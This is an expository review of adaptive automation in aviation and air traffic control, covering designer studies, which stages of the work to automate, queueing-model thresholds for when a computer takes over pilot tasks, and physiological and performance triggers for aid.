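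When the computer helps with the background task, the pilot stays involved in the new situation, which is likely to need the most judgment. Background tasks are also often routine and well defined, which makes them easier to automate. One designer's rule in the exercise was that if a new task arrives when workload is high, the computer should help with the background tasks, unless the aircraft is under attack. The exception makes sense because routine flying may be what keeps the pilot alive during an attack. Even without an attack, some background tasks are hard to hand over completely. In Hancock's example, a computer holds the aircraft's height in very low flight so that the pilot can release weapons, but the pilot still has to monitor it.

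Taking over a background task also helps only if it frees the kind of attention that the new task needs. In one experiment, 60 undergraduates drove a simulated ground robot along a route with a joystick while watching its video feed for armed people and a map for icons that appeared, disappeared or moved. The map alternated between easy periods, with four changes a minute, and hard ones, with three times as many icons and ten changes a minute that were less conspicuous. To help them, 31 of the students heard a sound whenever the map changed, while the other 29 had automatic driving.

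Without the aid, both groups correctly identified about 44% of the changes. With it, the students who heard the sound identified 64%, and those with automatic driving 48%. Automatic driving freed the students' hands, but the other two tasks needed their eyes. The sound did part of the task being measured, so the higher score is unsurprising. If it had also freed visual attention, the students should have spotted more armed people, but the kind of aid made no significant difference to that. The students who heard the sound also reported more effort (74 against 62 on a 100-point scale). The experimenters deliberately made the driving easy, so automating it could free little attention. A more demanding background task might have given a different result.

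The experimenters also tested intermittent help. Students identified fewer changes with it than with constant help (46% against 52%) but spotted more armed people (75% against 71%). These figures are hard to use as evidence about adaptive aiding because of the schedule. Demand switched every six minutes and the aid switched on or off three minutes later, so students had help for half the time whether demand was high or low.

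### What four designers chose

Andes and Rouse wanted to find out what designers base such choices on. Their four designers, one of whom worked with a former Air Force pilot, had between one and fifteen years' experience of adaptive aiding, seven on average. They read the mission as a story, then chose for each of its 42 events whether to help with foreground tasks, background tasks or both, and which form of help to use, if any. They also ranked their reasons for helping, said what should switch the aid on, and rated how much the operator needed to know about it. They then rated how much each of twelve considerations mattered to the aid's success. The whole exercise took about five and a half hours.

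Designers 1 and 2 mainly gave reasons related to the operator, such as high workload, worsening performance or a request for help. Designers 3 and 4 mainly considered the task: how practical it was to automate, how much it mattered tactically, and whether it suited a person or a machine.

These reasons did not predict how much help the designers chose. Designer 1 chose allocation (giving the whole task to the computer) in 26 events, partitioning (dividing the task) in 13, transformation (making it easier) in one and no help in two. Designer 2 had similar concerns but chose allocation 12 times, partitioning 11 times, transformation once and no help 18 times. Designers 3 and 4 left the pilot unaided more often than Designer 1 but less often than Designer 2.

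The rules the designers described afterwards help explain the gap. As Andes and Rouse interpret them, Designers 1, 3 and 4 would let the computer carry out any well-defined task. Designer 2 would hand over a task only when the operator couldn't attend to it, and had a rule of doing nothing while everything was going as expected. Only Designer 2 was really starting from manual control. But Designers 2 and 4 agreed on reserving critical decisions, such as launching a weapon, for the pilot.

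Andes and Rouse report that each designer was highly consistent. They built a statistical model for each designer that predicted the form of help from the designer's other answers about an event. The models were right for 60%, 81%, 74% and 83% of events for Designers 1 to 4. The result for Designer 1 is not evidence of consistency, because guessing "allocation" every time would have been right for 26 of 42 events, or 62%. The models did much better than guessing the most common choice for Designers 2 and 4, whose most common choices accounted for 43% and 45% of events.

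Even there, the models measure only whether a designer's answers on one sheet are consistent with each other. No designer specified the same mission twice, so the study can't show whether a designer would make the same choices a month later. The models were worst at predicting transformation, which Andes and Rouse attribute to the many different ways of changing a task that the category covers. A simpler explanation is that the models had almost no examples to learn from, since Designers 1 and 2 chose transformation once each and Designer 4 never did.

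Rouse's framework doesn't settle the design, because people who knew it well and had the same material reached very different answers. One large disagreement is enough to establish that, but a sample of four is too small to show how common each approach is among designers, or whether experience or having a pilot in the team makes a difference. It also can't show who was right, since nobody built the aids or flew with them.

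The designers agreed more closely on what would make an aid succeed. Two considerations tied for first across all four sets of ratings: whether the aid would behave reliably in novel situations as well as normal ones, and whether the technology to build it existed. Each designer placed both in the top four, although Designer 1 placed ease of introducing and removing the aid first, and Designer 4 placed users' attitude to it first. Andes and Rouse infer that designers want to know which form of help works for which task, and under what conditions, so they would get little from experiments showing only that people do better with an aid than without one.

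### Which stage of the work gains from help

Dividing the work into stages is one way to supply such evidence. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The pilot looking for vehicles would scan the ground, work out what the objects are, choose which to attack, and fire.

Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, applied adaptive help to each stage separately. Seven of their 47 student participants took part in a pilot study to set criterion levels for the measurements. The other 40 completed two 20-minute trials of simulated air traffic control while monitoring a gauge. The gauge task measured workload, which determined when the computer helped with the traffic. Other trials used manual control throughout.

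Kaber and colleagues predicted that people would adapt better to help with acquiring information and acting than to help with analysis and decisions, and the results supported this. The form of help mattered particularly when the students were back on manual control. Students also did better with adaptive help than with manual control the whole time.

The difference in the manual periods may depend on whether the person already has a plan when the help stops. Someone whose computer has been gathering information has still been analysing the traffic and making the decisions, so they know the plan, but someone whose computer has been making the decisions may have to work one out from scratch. Kaber and colleagues compare help that comes and goes to unreliable automation, citing a 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury in which an aid sometimes failed. People whose aid only gave them information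 coped better with the failures than people whose aid recommended decisions, with or without the information. The comparison is imperfect, because an unreliable aid can give bad advice, while one that is switched off gives none.

Kaber, Perry and colleagues (2006) again found that people performed better with help in acquiring information and acting than with help in analysis. Help with analysis and decisions also raised workload, which the researchers attributed to the visual demands of the displays. It is therefore unclear whether the disadvantage came from the stage being automated or from the way the help was displayed. Air traffic control is already visually demanding, and an aid that adds projected flight paths or a list of recommendations gives controllers more to read. If the same advice came by voice, or replaced something on the screen, the disadvantage might shrink or disappear.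 The robot experiment is consistent with this, since the aid's value there depended on whether it relieved the kind of attention that was in short supply.

Help with decisions can work for people who know the job. In a 1997 study by Hilburn and colleagues, described by Kaber and colleagues, experienced air traffic controllers handled simulated arrivals with a computer that detected conflicts between aircraft and advised how to resolve them. Their mental workload rose least when the advice was available only in heavy traffic, rather than always or never. The study didn't compare decision help with any other kind, so it doesn't contradict the ranking of stages, but it is a reason not to rule out decision help on the evidence of students who were new to the task.

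Some of the other evidence on stages comes from very few people. *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing* describes two experiments with 16 participants in total. Eight of them took part in the one that compared help with different functions, which is enough to reliably detect only a large difference. A designer could reasonably begin with help in gathering information and carrying out actions, which also leaves the judgment with the person. But the ranking comes mostly from air traffic simulations, and it could well reverse for a task where the analysis is the hard part.

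### Questions for an assessor

An assessor looking at a proposed division of the targeting task could begin with these:

- Can the pilot and the computer both do the task well enough in the conditions in which it will change hands? A computer that identifies vehicles well in clear air may be useless in haze.
- What will the pilot still be doing while the aid is on? The answer should include finding the computer's marks, checking them and rejecting the false ones.
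- Which task is overloading the pilot, and does the help free the kind of attention that this task needs?
- If the computer takes the new task, how much will the pilot know about the situation when the help stops? If it takes a background task instead, how soon would the pilot notice a failure?
- Would another competent designer, given the same mission, have chosen the same form of help? If not, what evidence favours this one?

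The assessor also has to ask what the operator will know about the aid. Andes and Rouse distinguish procedural, process and product information, and their four designers rated how much of each an operator needs. All four rated product information highly, meaning the aid's output and what it normally looks like. Only Designer 3 gave a high average rating to process information, which is about how the aid works. For procedural information, Designers 1 and 2 gave moderate ratings and Designers 3 and 4 were at opposite extremes. Some of that spread may come from the wording. Andes and Rouse define procedural information in one place as knowing when to use the aid and in another as knowing what it is doing, both of which an operator needs.

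Procedure concerns whether the pilot can see at a glance if the computer is searching, identifying or doing nothing, and whether the pilot knows when to rely on it. This matters most under partitioning, where the pilot and the computer must each keep track of which part of the task the other has done.

Process information covers what the computer looks for and what it throws away. With a clutter filter, pilots need this information to know what might be missing from the picture. Designer 4 gave it high priority whenever the aid produces alternatives for the pilot to evaluate, and a pilot probably couldn't judge a list of targets without knowing where it came from. Pilots can't study the computer's methods during an attack, so they have to learn most of this in training.

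For product, does the pilot know what the output looks like when it is correct and when the aid is failing? An empty display could mean that there are no vehicles or that the search has stopped, and the pilot has to be able to tell which.

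## Setting the point at which the computer steps in

A designer who lets the computer deal with warnings from the aircraft's systems also has to decide how many warnings must accumulate before it steps in. If it steps in too late, the pilot is already overloaded, and if it steps in too early, the pilot hardly ever handles warnings by hand. Rouse's group treated this as a problem about waiting lines, which makes it possible to calculate the drawbacks of each choice.

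Giving tasks to the computer can be worthwhile even when it is no better at them than the pilot. Chien, Davis and colleagues (1975), in *Computer-Aided Decision-Making for Flight Operations*, describe the first working system from the Illinois cockpit project. They argue that a pilot with many tasks may not have time to do each one acceptably, so a computer that does some of them tolerably well frees the pilot to concentrate on the others. On this argument, how much the computer helps depends on how much work is waiting.

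### Two servers and one line

In the queueing model, events that need action arrive at random, like customers at a counter, and wait for one of two "servers", the pilot or the computer. Each event takes some time to deal with. The pilot scans the displays in order of priority and deals with the first event that needs attention, and the computer does the same. Steering has the highest priority, so if the aircraft drifts off course, the pilot interrupts a checklist and returns to it later. The model predicts how long events wait and the "server occupancy", which is what Rouse's group called the share of time each server is busy.

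Rouse simulated this arrangement in 1977, varying the number of tasks, the time between events, the difference in speed between person and computer, the chance that either made a mistake, and how much information each had about what the other was doing. In *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976) report from his earlier simulations that the more information the person and computer had about each other's actions and plans, the fewer conflicts there were and the better the whole system performed.

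Walden and Rouse (1977), in *A queueing model of pilot decision making*, applied the model to people working without a computer. When events came more often, they waited longer, but people took about as long as before to deal with each one, so the extra delay came from time in the queue. Events also waited longer when people had to steer, though a harder route made no further difference. False alarms, where someone "corrected" a system that was working, were more common when steering was easy and events were rare. This is some evidence that too little work also harms performance, which is a reason not to let the computer clear the queue whenever it can.

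Chu and Rouse then proposed a rule for the computer. Each kind of event has a weight *c* for how much it costs to leave it waiting, and *n* is the number of events of that kind in the line. At every arrival, the computer works out

*c*₁*n*₁ + *c*₂*n*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*n*ₖ

and joins in if the total has passed an upper threshold, *M*. It withdraws when the total has dropped to a lower one, *m*.

### What a threshold does to the line

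An invented example with one kind of task shows how such a rule works. Tasks arrive at an average of 0.8 a minute, and the person and the computer can each finish an average of one a minute. The times between arrivals and the times needed to finish tasks are exponentially distributed, so a task that has already taken two minutes has the same expected time remaining as a new one. The computer works only while at least *N* tasks are present, including any in progress. If it stops partway through a task, the person continues it.

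Let *p*ₙ be the share of time, in the long run, when exactly *n* tasks are present. The number of tasks must rise from *n* − 1 to *n* as often as it falls back again. For any threshold of two or more, this gives the state equations:

0.8 *p*ₙ₋₁ = 1 × *p*ₙ, when *n* is below *N* (the person works alone)

0.8 *p*ₙ₋₁ = 2 × *p*ₙ, when *n* is *N* or more (both work)

With *N* = 4 and *p*₀ set to 1, the shares for one, two and three tasks are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. The share for four tasks is 0.2048, and each later share is 0.4 times the one before. All the shares, including *p*₀, add up to 3.293, so the true value of *p*₀ is 1/3.293, or about 30%. The shares for four or more tasks add up to 0.341, so the computer works 0.341/3.293, or about 10%, of the time. Multiplying each share by its number of tasks, adding up the results and dividing by 3.293 gives a mean of 1.58 tasks present. Dividing that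 mean by the arrival rate gives the mean time from a task's arrival to its completion, about 2.0 minutes.

| The computer helps with | Person works | Computer works | Mean number of tasks present | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0% | 4.0 | 5.0 min |
| 4 or more tasks present | 70% | 10% | 1.58 | 2.0 min |
| 3 or more | 65% | 15% | 1.27 | 1.6 min |
| 2 or more | 57% | 23% | 0.95 | 1.2 min |

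A computer that steps in only when four or more tasks are present works a tenth of the time and cuts the mean time per task by 60%. Most of the delay comes from these pile-ups, which occur 41% of the time without help, and the computer shortens them. If it steps in at two tasks instead of four, it works more than twice as much but saves only another 0.8 minutes per task.

The right threshold depends on what Rouse's 1988 review, *Adaptive aiding for human/computer control*, calls operational requirements. If tasks must take no more than two minutes on average, a designer who starts from manual control should choose the highest threshold that meets this requirement. In the table, that threshold is 4, because a threshold of 5 gives an average of 2.3 minutes.

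A designer who only minimizes delay will choose the lowest threshold available. Chu and Rouse write that if running the computer and switching it on and off carry almost no penalty, the optimal policy is to leave it on all the time. They avoided that conclusion by adding a second condition, that the pilot's workload should stay near an acceptable level. Their threshold therefore depends on a judgment about how busy a pilot should be, which can't be derived from queueing theory.

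### Chu and Rouse's thresholds and experiment

To find suitable thresholds, Chu and Rouse simulated 10,000 events in an aircraft with six systems that could need attention. They aimed to keep the pilot busy about 70% of the time (which, as it happens, is what a threshold of 4 does in the invented case). All events had equal weight, and they arrived at a rate of either 0.0167 or 0.0333 a second. The computer worked at the pilot's speed and withdrew only when no event needed service. The simulation gave these values of *M*:

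| | Events at the low rate | Events at the high rate |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot steers | 7 | 3 |
| Pilot steers | 3 | 1 |

The computer should step in sooner when the pilot is busier. If tasks in the invented case arrive at 1.2 a minute instead of 0.8, the mean time with a threshold of 4 rises to about 2.5 minutes, and the designer has to lower the threshold to 3 to get it back under two. Chu and Rouse suggested working out a table of thresholds beforehand, so that in flight the computer would only have to estimate the current conditions and look up the right threshold.

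For the experiment, eight male engineering students trained on a screen with flight instruments, a map and six dials for systems such as navigation, fuel and hydraulics. When a dial's pointer swung downward, the student called up a checklist for that system and worked through it level by level. Each student did sixteen runs, and in some of them also had to use a joystick to fly the simulated aircraft, which handled like a Boeing 707.

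The computer could do the same checklists, and made no mistakes. Before it took a checklist, a symbol for the relevant system flashed for four seconds, during which the student could take the job instead. This is close to level 6 on Sheridan's scale. The standard rule used a threshold of 3. In some of the runs where the autopilot could fail, Chu and Rouse tried a rule that lowered the threshold to 1 whenever the student was flying by hand. The table gives the average time in seconds from an event until the action was completed, with events at the high rate.

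| | No aid | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 3, or 1 when flying by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot steers | 15.8 | 13.2 | Not tried |
| Student steers | 27.8 | 19.2 | Not tried |
| Autopilot may fail | 19.0 | 15.5 | 13.3 |

The effect of the aid and the further gain from changing the threshold were both statistically significant. The aid also made delays more predictable. When students were steering and events were frequent, the standard deviation of the waiting time fell from nearly 29 seconds to about 12. In the easiest condition, with the autopilot on and few events, the aid made practically no difference (9.7 seconds without it and 9.8 with it). Presumably the line seldom reached the threshold, so the students did nearly everything by hand, as they should under a manual default.

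The students said the aid reduced their effort, and all of them favored it. But they didn't report less effort when the threshold changed. Chu and Rouse suggest that the lower threshold was rarely in effect, and that when it was, students were too busy restoring the autopilot to notice the extra help. The aid had no effect on how accurately the students flew the course.

Adding a second server that never makes mistakes predictably shortens the line. The experiment had no condition in which the computer was always on, so it can't show that a threshold is better than automating the checklists all the time. Under the model, a computer that was always on would probably have shortened delays even more. The comparison between the two threshold rules is more informative because only the timing of the computer's help differed.

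Chu and Rouse measured the model's parameters directly and didn't adjust them afterward to fit the results, so its predictions were a fair test. They were very close when the autopilot was on. For students who steered, the model predicted that the aid would save 13.3 seconds per event at the high rate and 2.6 at the low rate, but the actual savings were 8.6 and 6.5 seconds. The predicted saving was thus about five times as large at the high rate as at the low rate, while the measured saving was only about 1.3 times as large. Chu and Rouse attribute the error to rough estimates of the steering task. Until those estimates improve, designers shouldn't put much trust in the exact thresholds for a pilot who is flying by hand, which is when the threshold matters most.

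Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, also found that server occupancy correlated highly with people's ratings of their own effort. This supports using occupancy to set a workload limit, since the model can predict occupancy before anyone builds the aid. Whether a computer can detect a person's workload at a given moment is a separate problem.

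### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

In the invented case, the computer starts when a fourth task arrives and stops when the number falls back to three. The person and the computer together finish two tasks a minute, while only 0.8 arrive. Just after the computer starts, there is therefore a five in seven chance that a task is finished before another arrives, which stops the computer again. With three tasks left, there is a 44% chance that another arrives before the person finishes one, which restarts the computer. It starts about 7.5 times an hour and runs for an average of 50 seconds each time.

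The remedy is to have the computer start at one number of tasks and stop at a lower one, which engineers call hysteresis. If it starts at four tasks and stops only when one is left, completing a single task no longer stops it, because the number of tasks must first fall by three.

The state equations now have to keep track of whether the computer is on, because with two or three tasks present it may be either. Let *a*ₙ be the share of time with *n* tasks and the computer off, and *b*ₙ the share with *n* tasks and the computer on. The computer starts when a task arrives while three are present and it is off, and it stops when either server finishes a task while two are present and it is on. In the long run it must start as often as it stops, so

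0.8 *a*₃ = 2 *b*₂.

Solving this along with the equations for the other states gives the last line of the table.

| Starts at | Stops at | Starts per hour | Average stay | Computer works | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tasks | 1 task | 16.5 | 50 s | 23% | 1.19 min |
| 3 | 2 | 10.7 | 50 s | 15% | 1.59 min |
| 4 | 3 | 7.5 | 50 s | 10% | 1.98 min |
| 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 150 s | 14% | 1.69 min |

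Widening the gap between the thresholds can make tasks take more or less time, depending on which threshold the designer moves. If the computer starts at two tasks and stops at one, raising the starting point to four makes it start about a fifth as often, but each task takes half a minute longer because the person faces a longer line before help comes. If the computer starts at four and stops at three, lowering the stopping point to one makes tasks take less time, but the person does less of the work by hand because the computer works 14% of the time instead of 10%. The fairest comparison may be between a computer that starts at four and stops at one and a computer that starts at three and stops at two, because they do about the same amount of work. The one with the wider gap starts two thirds less often and adds about six seconds to each task.

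Six seconds seems a small drawback if each switch takes some of the pilot's attention. Suppose the pilot spends a total of 20 seconds noticing that help has arrived and later that it has gone. If the computer helps for 50 seconds, it relieves the pilot of 50 seconds of work but takes up 20 seconds of attention, so 40% of the benefit is lost. If it helps for 150 seconds, the loss is 13%. If switching took 50 seconds of attention, a computer with no gap between its thresholds would save the pilot no work.

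Queueing theorists had reached a similar rule before Chu and Rouse's work. The review by Rouse and colleagues describes several proofs that, if switching a server on has a fixed cost, the best policy is to wait for a certain number of customers before doing so. Chu and Rouse drew on C. E. Bell's version, in which the server then stays on until the line is empty, and used the same stopping point in their simulation.

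This part of the result may not carry over to a cockpit. Bell's line has only one server, so switching it off early leaves customers with nobody to serve them, whereas a pilot can deal with the last few events unaided. Chu and Rouse assumed the stopping point and searched only for the starting point, so their thresholds don't show that the computer should stay on until everything is finished. Switching it off earlier is probably better if the pilot is meant to do most of the work by hand.

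### What the simple case leaves out

The computer in the invented case never makes a mistake. If it got a quarter of its tasks wrong, and somebody noticed each mistake at once and returned the task to the line, the mean time per task with a threshold of 4 would rise only from 2.0 to 2.1 minutes, because the computer does so little of the work. Unnoticed mistakes are a much bigger problem. A task done wrongly leaves the line just like one done correctly, so a fast but inaccurate computer gets excellent results on every measure in the table. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 2 increases the number of tasks the computer finishes from about 6 to about 14 an hour, and so more than doubles the number of unnoticed mistakes.

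Chien and colleagues point out that if a computer is likely enough to fail, the pilot may spend more time monitoring it than the tasks would have taken. Their solution was to have the computer display its own status with green, yellow and red indicators, so that the pilot needed to look only when something was going wrong. They acknowledge that this requires a computer intelligent enough to detect the limits of its own abilities.

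The case also treats every task as equally important. With the weights in Chu and Rouse's rule, an engine fire could count as 4 and a minor warning as 1, so that a fire would bring in the computer as quickly as four minor warnings would. But the rule only determines when the computer joins, and the designer must still decide which task it takes. A classic result for a single server is to divide each task's penalty per minute of delay by the minutes the task takes, and to do the task with the highest ratio first. If a fuel problem has a penalty of 6 points per minute and takes three minutes to fix, its ratio is 2. A radio call with a penalty of 3 points per minute that takes one minute has a ratio of 3, so the server should take the call first, even though the fuel problem is more serious. This makes sense for ordinary delays, but a designer who applied it to emergencies would need to be very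 sure of the penalties.

Tasks also differ in length. Three long checklists may be more work than five short ones, but a rule that counts tasks can bring in the computer for the five and not the three. Rouse and colleagues mention an alternative that adds up the unfinished work in the line. The computer then needs an advance estimate of how long each task will take, which is plausible for a checklist and much less so for a diagnosis.

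Finally, the case assumes that the person always works at the same speed. Rencken and Durrant-Whyte (1993), in *A quantitative model for adaptive task allocation in human-computer interfaces*, describe a system that does not make this assumption. It also uses the computer as a back-up, but it continually measures the speed and error rate of both the person and the computer. It uses a model of the person to estimate how their ability is changing. A tired pilot who takes longer over each event could then get help sooner than a rested one.

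### When the threshold is too low

With a threshold of 2, the computer in the invented case joins in whenever the person is working on one task and another is waiting. It does 29% of the tasks, compared with 13% when the threshold is 4. For 84% of its working time, only two or three tasks are present. Most people would not call that an overload, and if the requirement is a mean time of two minutes, the person could have met it with much less help.

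With a threshold of 1, the lowest setting, the computer may take a task even when it is the only one, so the designer has to decide whether the computer or the person goes first. Suppose the computer does, perhaps just because it notices new tasks sooner, and the person joins in only if there is a second task. One server still works when one task is present and both work when there are more, so the state equations are the same as for a threshold of 2 and the mean time per task is still 1.2 minutes. But the person is now the back-up, working 23% of the time while the computer works 57%.

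A designer who looked only at delays could not tell these two systems apart, even though the person does 71% of the tasks in one and 29% in the other. To keep manual work the default, the specification has to set a minimum for the person's share of the tasks as well as a maximum for the delay. With a threshold of 4, the person does 87% of the tasks and the line still meets the two-minute requirement.

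## Detecting that the operator needs help

A computer can count the warnings waiting for a pilot because the aircraft's systems generate them, but most of the pilot's other work is hidden from it, such as planning the next turn, remembering a radio instruction or wondering why a gauge looks odd. A designer who wants the computer to step in when the pilot is overloaded therefore needs a sign of overload that the computer can detect. This may be an event in the mission, a drop in the pilot's performance, a signal from the pilot's body or the output of a model of the pilot.

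### Events in the mission

The simplest trigger is an event that usually makes the job harder, like the climb in the pop-up attack. Parasuraman and colleagues describe three ways of using such events, drawn from Barnes and Grossman's 1985 work. Under emergency logic, the computer acts without the pilot, for example when it detects a surface-to-air missile within a critical range. Under executive logic, it carries out the steps leading up to a decision and leaves the decision to the pilot. Under automated display logic, it takes over the less important displays so the pilot can concentrate on the most important tasks.

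None of this requires measuring the pilot. The crew can set the rules before the mission to suit current tactics, and they know when the computer will act. The commander of an Aegis ship already sets rules this way. Designers of such systems keep the rules few and simple so that the mission planner can understand what the rules will do, but even a few may interact in ways nobody foresaw.

Triggering help by events doesn't take the operator's state into account. Automated display logic, for instance, assumes that the event always pushes the pilot's workload over the limit. It therefore helps a very good pilot who could manage the climb alone, but not one who is overloaded by something that isn't on the list of events.

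### Performance that is starting to slip

A computer can instead monitor the operator's performance. Bennett (1997), in *Dynamically Adaptive Interfaces*, tested this in a flight simulation where pilots had to follow a planned low-level path and reach certain points on time. They normally flew with a conventional display and control stick. When the aircraft strayed too far from the path or the schedule, the computer added a display that showed how to steer back and made the stick resist movements that would take the aircraft further off course. Bennett also included "dead-bands" to stop the two interfaces from alternating rapidly, which is the same idea as using separate thresholds for starting and stopping.

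Two Air Force pilots flew with the conventional interface, the advanced one, and the adaptive one, which switched between the other two. They followed the path significantly better with the advanced and adaptive interfaces than with the conventional one, though their timing was better with the conventional interface than with the advanced one. There were no significant differences between the adaptive and advanced interfaces. A test with two pilots is too small to show that these two are equally good, but it gives no reason to think that the trigger added any benefit.

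If the computer steps in only when measured performance drops, the damage may already be done. Good performance can also hide the operator's need for help. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that pilots may perform very well only by working extremely hard or by neglecting less critical tasks. According to Bennett, people facing more work often put in more effort, so their performance barely changes until they get close to their limit, and then a small addition can make it collapse. Performance on the main task is therefore least informative just before the collapse, when a warning would be most useful.

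One remedy is to find a measure that worsens earlier, which Rouse called a leading indicator. The target-spotting task that Morris and colleagues developed provided an example in 1985. Andes and Rouse report that the average time people took to detect a target after it came into view began to increase about 20 seconds before they missed any. That would give a computer ample time to take over the spotting before the first miss.

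There are two problems with using this finding as a trigger. The first is that although detection usually slowed before a miss, a computer in flight has to predict misses from slow detection. If people often slow down for 20 seconds and then recover, most of the computer's interventions will be unnecessary, so a designer would need to know how often that happens.

The second problem is how the computer knows when a target has come into view. In the laboratory the experimenter put the target there. In a real search, a computer that knows the moment a target appears has already found it, and could simply tell the pilot. The measure could still work if the computer is good at noticing objects and bad at identifying them, or if it now and then inserts a test target of its own. (Test targets would have to be unmistakably harmless once found, which is awkward on a display used for aiming weapons.)

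Inserting test targets is a version of the secondary-task method, in which people's performance on a small extra task indicates how much capacity they have left. Parasuraman and colleagues considered variations of this method the most reliable measures of workload. It can identify a pilot who is performing well but has no capacity to spare. However, it also adds work for someone who may already have too much, unless the extra task is already part of the job.

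In two experiments by De Visser and colleagues, people supervised uninhabited aircraft and ground vehicles on a simulated reconnaissance mission. They identified targets, planned routes, handled messages and detected changes on a busy display. Before comparing forms of automation, the researchers ran a first experiment to establish how sensitive change detection was to different kinds of events and to set suitable levels of low and high workload for the second. This order was sensible because even a good aid would look useless if its trigger hardly responded to workload.

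A trigger also has to indicate the kind of overload, which Parasuraman and colleagues call diagnosticity, as distinct from sensitivity. A pilot overloaded with visual information may still cope well with speech. If the computer detects only "high workload" and takes over the radio, it relieves the pilot of a task that wasn't causing trouble. By 1992 researchers had made substantial progress on sensitive measures but much less on diagnostic ones.

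### Signals from the body

Someone supervising an automatic system may think hard for several minutes and then press one button, so performance measures capture very little of that effort. Signals from the brain, heart and eyes are available continuously, even when the person does nothing. In *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations*, Frame, Boydstun and Lopez (2019) expect physiological measures to be more accurate than people's own estimates of their workload, which may be too low or too high.

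These signals can also help to explain a change in performance. If a pilot starts reacting more slowly, the delay could come from interpreting a stimulus or from making the response. The P300, a brain response that occurs roughly 300 milliseconds after a significant stimulus, mainly reflects interpretation. If it changes along with the reaction time, the extra delay probably comes from interpreting the stimulus. Heart rate variability, particularly at around 0.1 cycles a second, is easier to record but less diagnostic, since many things affect it.

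A physiological trigger needs a profile of each pilot that links signals to states such as high workload or low alertness. During the flight, one program compares the current signals with the profile to estimate the pilot's state, and a second program uses that estimate to decide whether to change anything. DARPA funded work on such a link between pilot and aircraft in the 1970s.

The profile is necessary because raw brain measurements are hard to interpret. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that a reaction time of 200 milliseconds is fast in almost any setting, but nobody can interpret a P300 of 15 microvolts without knowing how the experiment and the recording were done. Cockpits are also electrically noisy, a computer that has to react quickly can't average over many repetitions of the same stimulus, and pilots may not want a machine to monitor their brains.

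The best-known brain-signal system came from NASA. In 1995 Pope, Bogart and Bartolome described it in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator automated engagement*. It calculates the power of the brain's electrical activity in three frequency bands, theta (slow), alpha (faster) and beta (faster still), and combines them into an index of engagement:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

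The engagement index is EEG beta power divided by the sum of alpha and theta power. If beta power is 6 units, alpha 8 and theta 4, the index is 0.5. People did a tracking task that the computer could also do. Under "negative feedback", the computer took over the tracking when the index rose and returned it to the person when the index fell. Because tracking by hand tends to raise engagement and watching the computer tends to lower it, this switching keeps engagement near a middle level, much as a thermostat does with temperature.

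Pope and his colleagues used this loop to compare possible indices. A good index should produce regular, fairly rapid switching under negative feedback but not under positive feedback, where the computer reinforces whatever state the person is in. Regular switching is the hot-potato trading that Andes and Rouse wanted to avoid. It is useful evidence that the index responds to the change of task, but it doesn't show that the index measures overload or that a pilot would want to work that way. The system also breaks the First Law every time it gives the tracking back to the pilot.

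A later experiment, published by Prinzel, Scerbo, Pope and others in 2003, tested whether linking automation to the operator's brain signals improves performance. Some people had automation that followed their own brain signals, while others had the same pattern of automation without that link. Frame and colleagues report that people performed consistently better when the automation followed their own signals. This is a much better comparison than aid against no aid because both groups got the same amount of help with the same number of interruptions. The advantage must therefore come from giving help at moments that suited the individual.

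In 2007 Wilson and Russell applied a similar approach to overload, in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*. They trained an artificial neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to tell high from low workload in real time while people operated simulated uninhabited aircraft. The aid came on when the network detected high workload. People did significantly better than with no aid, and they improved more than when the aid came on at random. The improvement was larger still when the researchers set the difficult level of the task for each person instead of using the group average.

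The random condition rules out the possibility that any help would have worked as well, but it doesn't show that the physiological signals were necessary. The experimenters controlled the task's difficulty, so a computer that knew the current difficulty could have switched on the aid at the right times without sensors. Physiological triggers are worth using only if they detect something that can't be inferred from the task, such as fatigue, a bad day, or a pilot who finds the problem harder than most people do. The advantage of individual settings suggests that such differences between people matter, but a designer could also allow for them with a short skill test before the mission.

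Day-to-day changes in an operator's physiological signals also make detection harder. In *The effects of day-to-day variability of physiological data on operator functional state classification* (2012), Christensen, Estepp and colleagues recorded brain signals from well-trained people who did several tasks at once on five days within a month, and tried three methods of classifying their workload. All three did well above chance, but significantly worse when they learned from one day's signals and classified another's. Some changes to the method recovered much of the loss. Accuracy within a single session therefore overstates how well a detector will work the next week, and using a detector trained on one pilot with another adds a further difficulty. Neither accuracy figure shows whether help at the moments the detector picks out would improve the pilot's performance, which only an experiment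 with the aid running can establish.

### Predicting what the person will do

A model can sometimes replace the sensors. If the computer can infer what the pilot intends to do and how much capacity that will take, it can act before anything goes wrong. The automatic aid in the experiments by Morris and colleagues relied on models of human performance.

Some models represent the pilot's intentions. In work by Norman Geddes, the computer interprets a pilot's actions by matching them to scripts, which are typical sequences of steps towards a goal. A pilot who slows down, lowers the flaps and then lowers the wheels is evidently landing, so the computer can prepare the next checklist. Geddes also allowed for people having thoughts and goals of their own, while other models of the time were based on the assumption that people have only the goals the task imposes.

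Andes and Rouse expect inferences about a person to be accurate when the task has a definite structure, and poor when the person has a lot of discretion. Combat is difficult because the enemy tries to create situations that nobody has a script for. The pilot may then do something new for a good reason, and the computer may mistake it for confusion.

Intentions matter even when nobody is overloaded, because a computer that works alongside a person has to avoid doing the same job. It can ask the person, or it can predict. Revesman and Greenstein (1986), in *Application of a Mathematical Model of Human Decisionmaking for Human-Computer Communication*, proposed prediction, on the grounds that answering the computer adds to the person's workload. *Validation and application of a model of human decision making* (1983), which probably reports the same research, describes the model and its tests.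 People monitored machines in a simulated sheet-metal plant for failures. The model worked in two stages:

1. For each machine, it estimated the probability that the person had noticed an event there. It used discriminant analysis, a statistical method for sorting cases into groups, in this case noticed and unnoticed events.
2. It then calculated the best action for a person who had noticed those events. For this it used dynamic programming, which finds a good sequence of decisions by breaking the problem into smaller ones.

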